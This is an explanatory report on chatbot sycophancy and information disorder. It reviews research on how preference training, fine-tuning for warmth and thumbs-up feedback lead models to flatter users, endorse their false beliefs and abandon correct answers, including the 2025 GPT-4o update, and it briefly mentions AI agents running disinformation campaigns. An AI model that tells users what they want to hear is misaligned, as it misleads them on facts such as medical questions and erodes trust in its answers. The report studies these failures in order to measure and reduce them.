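# Sycophantic Chatbots, AI-Generated Falsehoods and Information Disorder

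## Information disorder and the case against chatbots

Information disorder is the spread of misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. Misinformation is false content that people pass on without meaning to deceive or harm anyone. Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads to deceive or harm. Malinformation is true content that someone uses to do harm, for example by leaking it or stripping it of context. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan brought the three terms into wide use with *Information Disorder*, their 2017 report for the Council of Europe.

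Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the worry about information disorder has turned to general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Critics complain that chatbots agree with users who are wrong, and that the same systems produce false text, images and video at very little cost. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 11 new laws, policies and drafts on false or harmful online content worldwide in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Most of these deal with people who post content and platforms that carry it, so they are poorly suited to a chatbot's answers.

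### The 2017 scheme

Wardle and Derakhshan wanted to replace the phrase "fake news", which politicians had begun to use against any reporting they disliked. Their scheme sorts content by whether it is false and whether the person behind it means harm. They took an example of each kind from the French presidential election of 2017. After a gunman attacked police on the Champs-Élysées that April, people on social media passed on a false rumour that a second officer had died. This was misinformation, because they believed it. Someone also copied the website of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* and posted a story there claiming that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron's campaign, which was disinformation. Just before the final vote, hackers released a mass of emails from Macron's campaign, when French election rules left it almost no time to respond. Wardle and Derakhshan classed the leak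 as malinformation, which is genuine material used to cause harm, though the campaign said the leakers had mixed in forgeries, which would make it partly disinformation.

The scheme also breaks any instance of information disorder into three elements. The agent is whoever creates, produces or distributes the message, and has some motive for doing so. The message is the content, including its format and style. The interpreter receives the message, makes some sense of it and may act on it. A message passes through three phases: creation, when someone conceives it; production, when someone turns it into a media product; and distribution, when someone makes it public. Each phase can involve different agents. One person may have invented the Saudi story, another laid out the counterfeit page, and thousands of others shared the link. A reader who shared it in good faith was spreading misinformation,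 even though the page began as disinformation.

Wardle and Derakhshan did consider machines, since one of their questions about the agent is whether it uses automated technology. In 2017 that mostly meant bots, automated accounts that post and repost, and people generally created the messages those bots spread.

Abbas and colleagues set out the kinds as a grid of truth against intent, which comes to this:

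| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| No harm meant | (no category) | Misinformation |
| Harm meant | Malinformation | Disinformation |

The empty cell looks harmless enough. True content that nobody means to use for harm is what most people would call ordinary information.

### Chatbots and the models behind them

A large language model is a program that developers train on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert panel's review for governments, describes the training in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever its output is wrong. This produces a base model that has broad information but has not yet been refined to respond in a particular way. In post-training,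 developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They then build a product around it. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

Early chatbots answered only from patterns learned in training. Many current ones first search the web, copy passages from the pages they find into the model's input, and generate an answer from those passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, describes such systems as gatekeepers because they select, compress and reframe information before anyone reads it. Şimşek cites Reuters Institute figures for December 2025 showing that 24 percent of the general population, and 40 percent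 of adults aged 18 to 24, used AI search and retrieval tools weekly.

A chatbot's answer merges the creation, production and distribution phases of the 2017 scheme. The message takes shape and reaches its interpreter within seconds. No editor reviews it between phases, and usually no other reader sees it and can object.

### Falsehoods without an author

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent book or court ruling. Under a strict reading of the grid, it is misinformation, since the content is false and nobody meant harm. The survey *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024) classifies it this way with little discussion, equating AI-generated misinformation with hallucination.

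But the category of misinformation was built around people who are mistaken. The Parisians who passed on the rumour about the second officer believed it, and each of them could have checked it or taken it back. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that a hallucination involves no belief, no intent to communicate and often no identifiable author. It arises from gaps in the training data, a training process that outsiders cannot inspect, and filters that miss subtle errors. Vague or contradictory questions from users also make a false answer more likely. Shao still classifies hallucinations as misinformation, but only by widening the definition to any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause.

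Some philosophers prefer the word "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Bullshit differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it, and from honest error, in which the speaker is trying to say something true. Krueger and Osler (2025) adopt this description in *AI Gossip*, arguing that chatbots produce text that looks like factual claims "without any concern for" its truth. They add that some of the output is better understood as gossip, which has its own harms. The bullshit account explains why chatbots present fabricated and correct citations in the same confident tone. It applies less well when a person repeats a hallucination, because that person usually cares whether it is true.

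Where the scheme identifies no agent behind a falsehood, courts and tribunals have so far held a person or company responsible. Abbas and colleagues describe cases in several countries in which court filings cited sources that an AI system had made up. The people who had used the text were penalized, typically with a fine, a warning or a referral to the bar. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in 2024, in a case that Shao also mentions, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

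Unintended falsehood is a significant concern in the literature. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks described in published frameworks. The catalogue attributes 89 percent of its entries on "false or misleading information" to AI, and classifies 74 percent of those as unintentional. These figures reflect what authors worry about and do not measure how often such falsehoods occur.

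Deliberate campaigns complicate the agent element in a different way. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) describes a shift in which autonomous agents (AI programs that plan and carry out a series of steps) increasingly replace the human actor. Its main example is a defensive system that investigates foreign manipulation, so offensive use is an inference from the fact that the same design could serve attackers. Even if the shift is real, the result is still disinformation because whoever sets the program's goal intends to deceive, though no person may have chosen the wording, the target or the moment.

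### True sentences that mislead

The empty cell in the grid matters because a chatbot can mislead someone using only true statements. Suppose a man who is convinced that a certain vaccine is dangerous asks a chatbot what is wrong with it. The chatbot lists five real side effects but leaves out that four are mild and the fifth is extremely rare. He comes away with a false picture of the risk.

Misinformation, on the strict definition, requires false content, and there was none in this case. Malinformation covers true content stripped of its context, but it requires someone who means harm, and a system that produces agreeable answers does not intend to harm the man's health. The case therefore fits no named category. Abbas and colleagues' broader definition of misinformation as "false or misleading" information would include it, because a one-sided selection of facts is misleading. Under that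 definition, however, checking whether each sentence is true is not enough to recognise misinformation, and somebody has to judge what a fair answer would have included.

Şimşek examines the same problem in terms of persuasion, using a classification by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. A system that detects a user's views and aligns its answers with them may reinforce those views and reduce the user's exposure to contrary evidence. Şimşek adds that AI systems may manipulate people even when the people who designed or deployed them did not intend it, for instance when developers train a system to win approval or clicks and influencing users happens to raise its score.

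*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) argues that for policymakers the line between misinformation and disinformation is "more semantic than substantive", since what matters for limiting harm is whether the content is inaccurate. This is attractive for hallucinations because it removes the need to find an author. But intent still determines which remedy makes sense, since a person who shares a falsehood by mistake may welcome a correction, while a propagandist will only rewrite the text. A test of accuracy also misses the problem with the vaccine answer, as does a test of intent. Only the scheme's interpreter element captures it, because what went wrong is visible only in what the man believed afterwards. Abbas and colleagues similarly argue that regulation in general should look beyond truth and falsity to whether harm occurs.

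### The charge in five premises

The case against general-purpose AI usually arrives as a list of worries. Laid out as an argument, it runs as follows.

1. Chatbots often endorse false beliefs that their users hold.
2. Endorsement makes users surer of those beliefs.
3. The same systems make false content cheaply for anyone who asks.
4. People who meet that content believe it, or come to distrust true content.
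5. Fabricated content returns to users in chatbots' answers.

Therefore general-purpose AI worsens information disorder.

Premises 1 and 2 concern private conversation. The behaviour in premise 1 is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the number of users has grown, research has moved from the risk of broadcasting misleading content at scale towards subtler forms of manipulation, including sycophancy.

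Premises 3 and 4 concern public content. According to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), language models let attackers fabricate and rewrite text cheaply, adapt it to a particular place or audience, and invent personas that can interact with real people. Şimşek adds that fabrication has become cheap while verification remains slow and costly. Premise 3 does not always depend on bad motives. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, distinguishes bad actors who use these systems to scale up their campaigns from ordinary users who unknowingly spread AI-generated falsehoods.

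Premise 5, that public content feeds back into private conversation, joins the two halves of the argument. This can happen by design, through attacks that tamper with the material fact-checkers and retrieval systems rely on. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* calls these attacks "evidence-level". It can also happen by accident. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The story's author meant it as a joke and Google did not set out to mislead anyone, but the falsehood still reached people who had asked a search engine a question.

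The two halves need separate evidence. If a chatbot agrees for several weeks with a woman's belief that her neighbours are spying on her, the harm to her may be grave. But if she tells nobody, the belief has not spread beyond one conversation, and it is a stretch to say that the public knows less than it did. Premises 1 and 2 support a claim about society only if such users pass their beliefs on, or if there are so many of them that the total harm matters by itself. Proof that a model can write convincing propaganda for a few cents establishes only premise 3. It does not show that the propaganda has misled anyone. Even a million fabricated articles harm nobody's beliefs if they go unread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that putting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

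*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues that hallucinations fall at random, so they may mislead individuals but are unlikely to build up into a misconception that a whole society shares. That seems right for made-up citations but less so for sycophancy, where the errors follow the user's own opinion. If a million people already hold the same false belief, agreeable answers push all of them the same way. The argument also doesn't hold for premise 5, where many people who ask the same question may get an answer drawn from the same bad page.

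Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion that chatbots worsen information disorder requires a comparison with what would happen without them. The man with the vaccine question might have found the same five side effects on a website, or heard about them from a friend who agreed with him just as readily. Chatbots also correct people, so any estimate of the harm has to weigh those conversations against the others. Pierri grants that AI agents show promise for correcting false beliefs, and notes that researchers lack reliable methods for measuring how AI-generated campaigns affect a society as a whole.

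## What sycophancy is and how training produces it

A chatbot's answer is sycophantic if it depends on some sign of what the user believes or hopes for, and is worse as a result. For example, a chatbot might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked a plain question, but answer "Sydney" if the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". A chatbot that answers "Sydney" even to the plain question may simply have learned something false. Researchers usually test whether an answer depends on such a sign by asking the same question with and without it.

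The earlier definition includes "warranted" as well as "accurate" because some questions, such as whether a poem is any good, have no single right answer. "Warranted" also covers the one-sided vaccine answer. The definition does not require a motive, since an answer can lean towards the user without the model having the goal of winning approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and describes a model that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval".

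### The forms it takes

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this with 15 famous poems. They checked that each assistant could name the right poet, then attributed the poem to a different poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

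Capitulation means giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence. Researchers usually test for it with a follow-up message such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India.

A model may also fit its answer to who the user appears to be. In a test set that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. These questions often have no agreed answer, so sycophancy is detected by checking whether users with different biographies get opposite answers to the same question.

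It is easy to get unearned praise from a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They told the chatbots either that the user had or had not written the text, or that the user liked or disliked it. Feedback on the same text was more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

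Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The main benchmark for it, ELEPHANT, scores advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. It also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrite some of these posts from the other person's side. If a model's answers find the narrator not at fault in both versions, they contradict each other, and the researchers can detect this without deciding who was right.

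These forms don't always increase or decrease together. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text distinguished the modes 57.8 percent of the time, while the models' internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. A single "sycophancy score" may therefore combine behaviours that need different remedies.

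### Politeness, empathy, hallucination and persuasion

Politeness is a matter of wording, so a chatbot can be polite and still correct the user, as in "I can see why you'd think so, but it's Canberra". Empathy acknowledges a feeling, and becomes sycophantic only when it also endorses a belief that the feeling doesn't support. If a woman thinks her neighbours are spying on her, a chatbot can say this sounds frightening without telling her she is right.

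A hallucination is false whether or not it pleases anyone, but it can also be sycophantic, as when a user asks for evidence for a pet theory and the model invents a paper that supports it. Persuasion differs from sycophancy in that it changes the user's position rather than fitting the answer to it. The two can be hard to separate in a long conversation, because agreement may itself make a person more confident.

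### Two hard cases

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false stance that the user's message conveys, whether openly or by implication. The implied stance can be the opposite of the stated one. Suppose a man writes that his father's death was his fault because he didn't get him to a doctor sooner, but he is plainly hoping to be told otherwise. If a chatbot tells him he is not to blame, a test that counts agreement with stated claims would pass the answer because it contradicts him, even though it agrees with the stance he implied.

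Whether the reassurance is sycophantic depends on whether it is warranted. If the father hid his symptoms, the reassurance is accurate, so it isn't sycophantic even though it is welcome. If the son ignored weeks of pleas for help, telling him he bears no responsibility at all is sycophantic, even though it contradicts what he said. The chatbot often lacks the information to determine which is true, and a fair answer would explain what his responsibility depends on. ELEPHANT's moral test similarly counts a verdict as sycophantic when it clears someone the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong.

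The other case is a model that changes its answer after a sound objection. A student points out that the chatbot dropped a minus sign, and it corrects the result. This is neither capitulation nor sycophancy, because the objection contained evidence and the new answer is better. The benchmark SycEval nonetheless calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one under pressure "progressive sycophancy", and a change from right to wrong "regressive". Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the benchmark but concentrated on regressive changes because they considered progressive ones "not clearly an error".

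Sycophancy is harder to identify if the student only writes "Are you sure?" and the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one. Someone's doubt may be slight evidence of a mistake, but a model that always gives way to it will abandon correct answers too. One exchange can't show whether the model is responding to evidence or just giving way. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) look at many exchanges in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. A model that responds to evidence should give up shaky answers more readily than firm ones. If it gives up both equally often, they call this compliance.

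### Training on human feedback

The usual explanation for sycophancy is post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. They first train it on example prompts with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it on human feedback, collecting many choices from people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

The choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. In the standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, the numbers have to predict the choices through this formula:

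P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 73 percent. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy raises an answer's reward only as far as raters notice it and care about it.

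Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high rewards, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from where it started. The penalty stops the chatbot from producing odd text that the reward model overrates. Training maximises the average reward minus w × KL, where w is the penalty weight and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. Shapira and colleagues write the exact solution as a reweighting in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/w), where r is the answer's reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/w), where gap is the difference between their rewards.

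A hypothetical example with made-up numbers illustrates how large this effect can be. A user states a misconception, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it.

- Raters prefer the agreeable wrong answer 55 times in 100. The reward gap that reproduces this rate is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.
- Before this training the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.25.
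- With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4.
- The new odds are about 1.86, so the chatbot now agrees about 65 percent of the time.

Training on raters' slight preference for agreement has turned it from a minority habit into the chatbot's usual response. The result is sensitive to the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, the chatbot would agree about 41 percent of the time, and with a weight of 0.05, about 93 percent. The result also depends on the starting point. A chatbot that agreed only 1 percent of the time before training would agree about 7 percent of the time afterward. If raters had instead preferred the correction 55 times in 100, the same training would have cut agreement from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

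Real training only approximates this example, which assumes two possible answers, a reward model that fits the raters perfectly and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. But the direction of the effect depends less on those details than on what raters prefer, which researchers can measure.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In early work, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that are now several generations old, and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 did worst on one measure, wrongly admitting a mistake on 98 percent of questions when challenged.

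"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings could contribute to sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in which people had already marked a preference. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

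*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also tested how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored replies to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates the case against ratings, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually favoured it, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45 percent of the time. Human raters also favoured sycophantic replies more often as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so vanity can't explain their choices. They had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which answer was right.

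Sharma and colleagues, whose paper is the one most often cited for the view that ratings produce sycophancy, found that ratings were only part of the explanation. When they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased, but some sycophancy was already there when that stage began.

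Shapira and colleagues later worked out when this amplification should happen. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, and falls if they earn less. Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less on average, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. To check how often agreement earns more, they took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

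On the remaining questions, which were the majority, the reward models favoured correction. This evidence suggests that preference training pushes towards agreement on some questions and correction on others, so its net effect depends on which questions dominate. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

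### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The company said the model was not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

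OpenAI put much of the blame on a change to the rewards. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI found this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But together the update's changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", and the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer as soon as it arrives, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

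OpenAI also had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company asked testers to judge tone and style but did not ask them to look for sycophancy. Some still found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, had responded well.

This is the closest thing to a public case study of the mechanism in a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But several things changed at once, and outsiders can't rerun the training without the thumbs signal, so it isn't an experiment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

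### Sycophancy before the ratings

If ratings were the main cause, a model should be much less sycophantic before developers train it on them. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. The table gives their scores for two forms of sycophancy, in percent.

| Model and form | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
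|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, regressive answer changes | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| OLMo 3, regressive answer changes | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Tülu 3, regressive answer changes | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| SmolLM3, social | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3, social | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3, social | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Social sycophancy rises sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and changes little afterwards. Across these two tests and a third on opinions, preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. For every model, the four datasets that evoked it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets built around personas tended to evoke it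 strongly.

This argument has a serious gap, which the researchers acknowledge. Developers often generate example answers with larger commercial models that have already been through preference training. A habit one company's model picked up from ratings could therefore pass to another company's model through those examples. The three models are also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

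Yao and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option rather than only the final choice. This let them separate how firmly a model favours its own answer from how far a user's suggestion shifts the probabilities. The distinction matters because training after the base stage made the models two to twenty times firmer, and a firmer model changes its answer less often even if the suggestion shifts the probabilities just as much.

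Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The models also ranked sources sensibly, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who usually gets things wrong. Some of this is hardly deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The results for capitulation were different. When the user only expressed doubt, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the trained assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had favoured only narrowly. When the user named an alternative, the assistants changed their answers to 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right. Most of them gave up strongly favoured answers almost as readily as narrowly favoured ones, which Yao and colleagues call compliance.

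This seems to clash with the high scores for base models in the table, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, and had another model grade the free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a single short message. Base models are also clumsy in conversation, and both teams had to discard some of the base models' output. In both studies, much of the behaviour arrived with supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu family, the model capitulated most straight after that stage, and preference training then reduced the capitulation.

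### Late layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each revising the output of the one before. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated where in this stack a user's opinion starts to affect the model's answer. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions preceded by a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7 percent of the time.

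The researchers followed the shift by reading off the answer the model would give if processing stopped at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the early layers favoured no option strongly, with or without the user's opinion. The two runs separated from about layer 16, and by about layer 19 the user's answer was ahead in the run with the opinion, while the correct answer pulled ahead over the same stretch in the run without it. "Overridden" may therefore be slightly the wrong word, since the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion was present.

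Wang and colleagues then swapped internal activity between the two runs. Inserting activity from the neutral run reduced sycophancy by 36 percent in Llama, and the reverse swap produced sycophancy where there had been none. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where changing the activity is close to replacing the answer itself. The result therefore confirms that late activity controls the output, but it does not show where the preference began.

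Wang and colleagues found that models agreed almost equally with users who called themselves experts and users who called themselves beginners. Agreement fell by an average of 13.6 percent when the prompt used "they believe" instead of "I believe". Wang and colleagues varied what users claimed about themselves, while Yao and colleagues compared named sources, including one that the prompt marked as unreliable. This difference may explain why the finding on expertise seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' ranking of sources. Still, it is hard to describe a model as weighing testimony when it agrees almost equally with self-described beginners and experts.

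### Training for warmth

Developers also train chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects more than tone in five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned the models on the rewrites. They instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings but keep every factual detail unchanged (the instructions are printed in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*).

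The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. In the study's illustration, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

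Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so the controls are important. Three of the models were fine-tuned the same way on responses rewritten in a cold, direct style, and they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in the smallest one. Shorter answers explained only a little of the effect. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

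The models seem to have carried over an association between a warm manner and agreeing with people. They did not simply copy errors from their new examples, because the rewriter had been told to leave the facts unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the association might come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to keep the peace, or from earlier preference training, in which raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Their experiment can't separate these sources, because all five models had already been trained as assistants. It also doesn't show that every warm chatbot must be less accurate. A developer could presumably train on examples of kind disagreement, though Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether that would work.

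### Commercial choice or by-product

Some critics regard sycophancy as a commercial design choice, a way to keep customers happy and coming back. Yang and colleagues lean towards this view. They point out that blaming "preference data" makes users responsible for a fault that developers profit from, even though developers choose the examples, personas and rewards. The GPT-4o episode gives this view some support, since the company's own testers raised doubts about the update, but it released the update anyway because users liked it. Companies also have a real incentive to make chatbots sycophantic, since people in experiments prefer them that way.

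But the company withdrew this behaviour after three days and published an account of its mistakes. This is weak evidence that it did not want the behaviour, because bad publicity may have forced the withdrawal. Open models are better evidence that sycophancy can arise without a commercial motive. OLMo and Tülu are sycophantic too, and they come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit with no subscribers to retain. Base models defer to a suggested answer even before they are trained to be pleasant. Sharma and colleagues' raters, who had nothing to gain, sometimes chose the sycophantic reply because it was well argued.

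Developers' methods make a large difference to sycophancy, which counts against the claim that it simply follows from human text and ratings. In Yao and colleagues' tests, one version of Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when a user named an alternative, while OLMo-2 gave up all of them, although both had learned from enormous quantities of human writing. In a preliminary check by Yang and colleagues, a collection of human preferences from outside the three models' training evoked the sycophantic pattern less than the developers' own datasets did.

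The tendency towards sycophancy probably comes from human text and human judgement, and developers' decisions largely determine how much of it reaches the user. Developers can cause sycophancy unintentionally by choosing a friendlier persona or counting thumbs-up clicks without checking what else changes. Yao and colleagues list three things a well-behaved model would do: keep a firm answer when the user offers no reason to change it, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was unsure to begin with. None of the models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one model.

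## How often chatbots endorse false claims

Published estimates of how often chatbots give in to a user who is wrong range from less than 0.1% of replies to 97% of conversations. Some of this variation reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from how hard the researchers pushed and what they counted as giving in. Premise 1 is that chatbots *often* endorse false beliefs, so it matters which estimates come from conditions that resemble ordinary use.

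### Three test designs

The simplest test includes a false belief in the question, such as a user saying they are fairly sure that Sydney is Australia's capital. People with misconceptions often write to chatbots this way, so the test is fairly realistic. But it usually ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a model that corrects the user once would do so again.

In other tests, the model answers correctly and the tester then objects. These tests show whether the model keeps its answer under pressure and which kinds of pressure are most effective. Their weakness is that "Are you sure?" may be a fair hint of a mistake. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* addresses this by measuring whether models accept correct suggestions, as well as how they respond to doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. A model that never changed its answer would therefore fail on the correct suggestions,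 even though it would resist every wrong one.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a user's disagreement influences language models apart from the reasons given for it. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that models had answered differently and presented one answer as a user's objection to the other. Models accepted the rival answer more readily when a user raised it as an objection than when they judged both answers as a neutral evaluator.

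The last design gives the model a persona, such as a simulated user with a political outlook, or a history, such as a real person's earlier chats. It can detect whether the model drifts towards the views of someone who never asks for agreement, and it comes closest to how chatbots with memory work. It is also the hardest to score, because political positions mix fact with opinion and some adaptation to the user is reasonable.

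### SycEval and its 58 percent

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found sycophancy in 58.19 percent of cases. They put mathematical and medical questions to Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old, and then disputed the answers. The objections came in four strengths, which *FIGS* (2026) describes in a critique of the benchmark. The weakest was a flat contradiction. The second added a claim of expertise, the third added a justification, and the strongest added a made-up citation.

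The 58 percent figure can be a poor guide to how often these models endorsed falsehoods, because it includes "progressive" changes from a wrong answer to the right one, which made up 43.52 percent of cases. Only 14.66 percent of cases went from right to wrong.

The 14.66 percent figure, by contrast, understates how often the models gave up correct answers. It is a share of all 15,345 usable replies, including the many that followed a wrong first answer and so couldn't change from right to wrong. Fanous and colleagues report that 43.52 percent of replies changed from wrong to right, so at most 56.48 percent followed a correct answer. Dividing 14.66 by 56.48 gives about 26 percent, so objections to correct answers produced wrong ones at least a quarter of the time.

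About three-quarters of these harmful changes (1,719 of 2,250) were on medical questions, possibly because a model can rework a disputed calculation but has to recall a medical fact. Fanous and colleagues also compared objections with prompts that included the user's position from the start. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that the models agreed more when the position came first. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to endorse a misconception when the user opens with it than when the user raises it afterwards.

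### Climate facts under objection

UNESCO and University College London published a much newer objection test in November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprint of a UN news story, the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by offering fabricated evidence.

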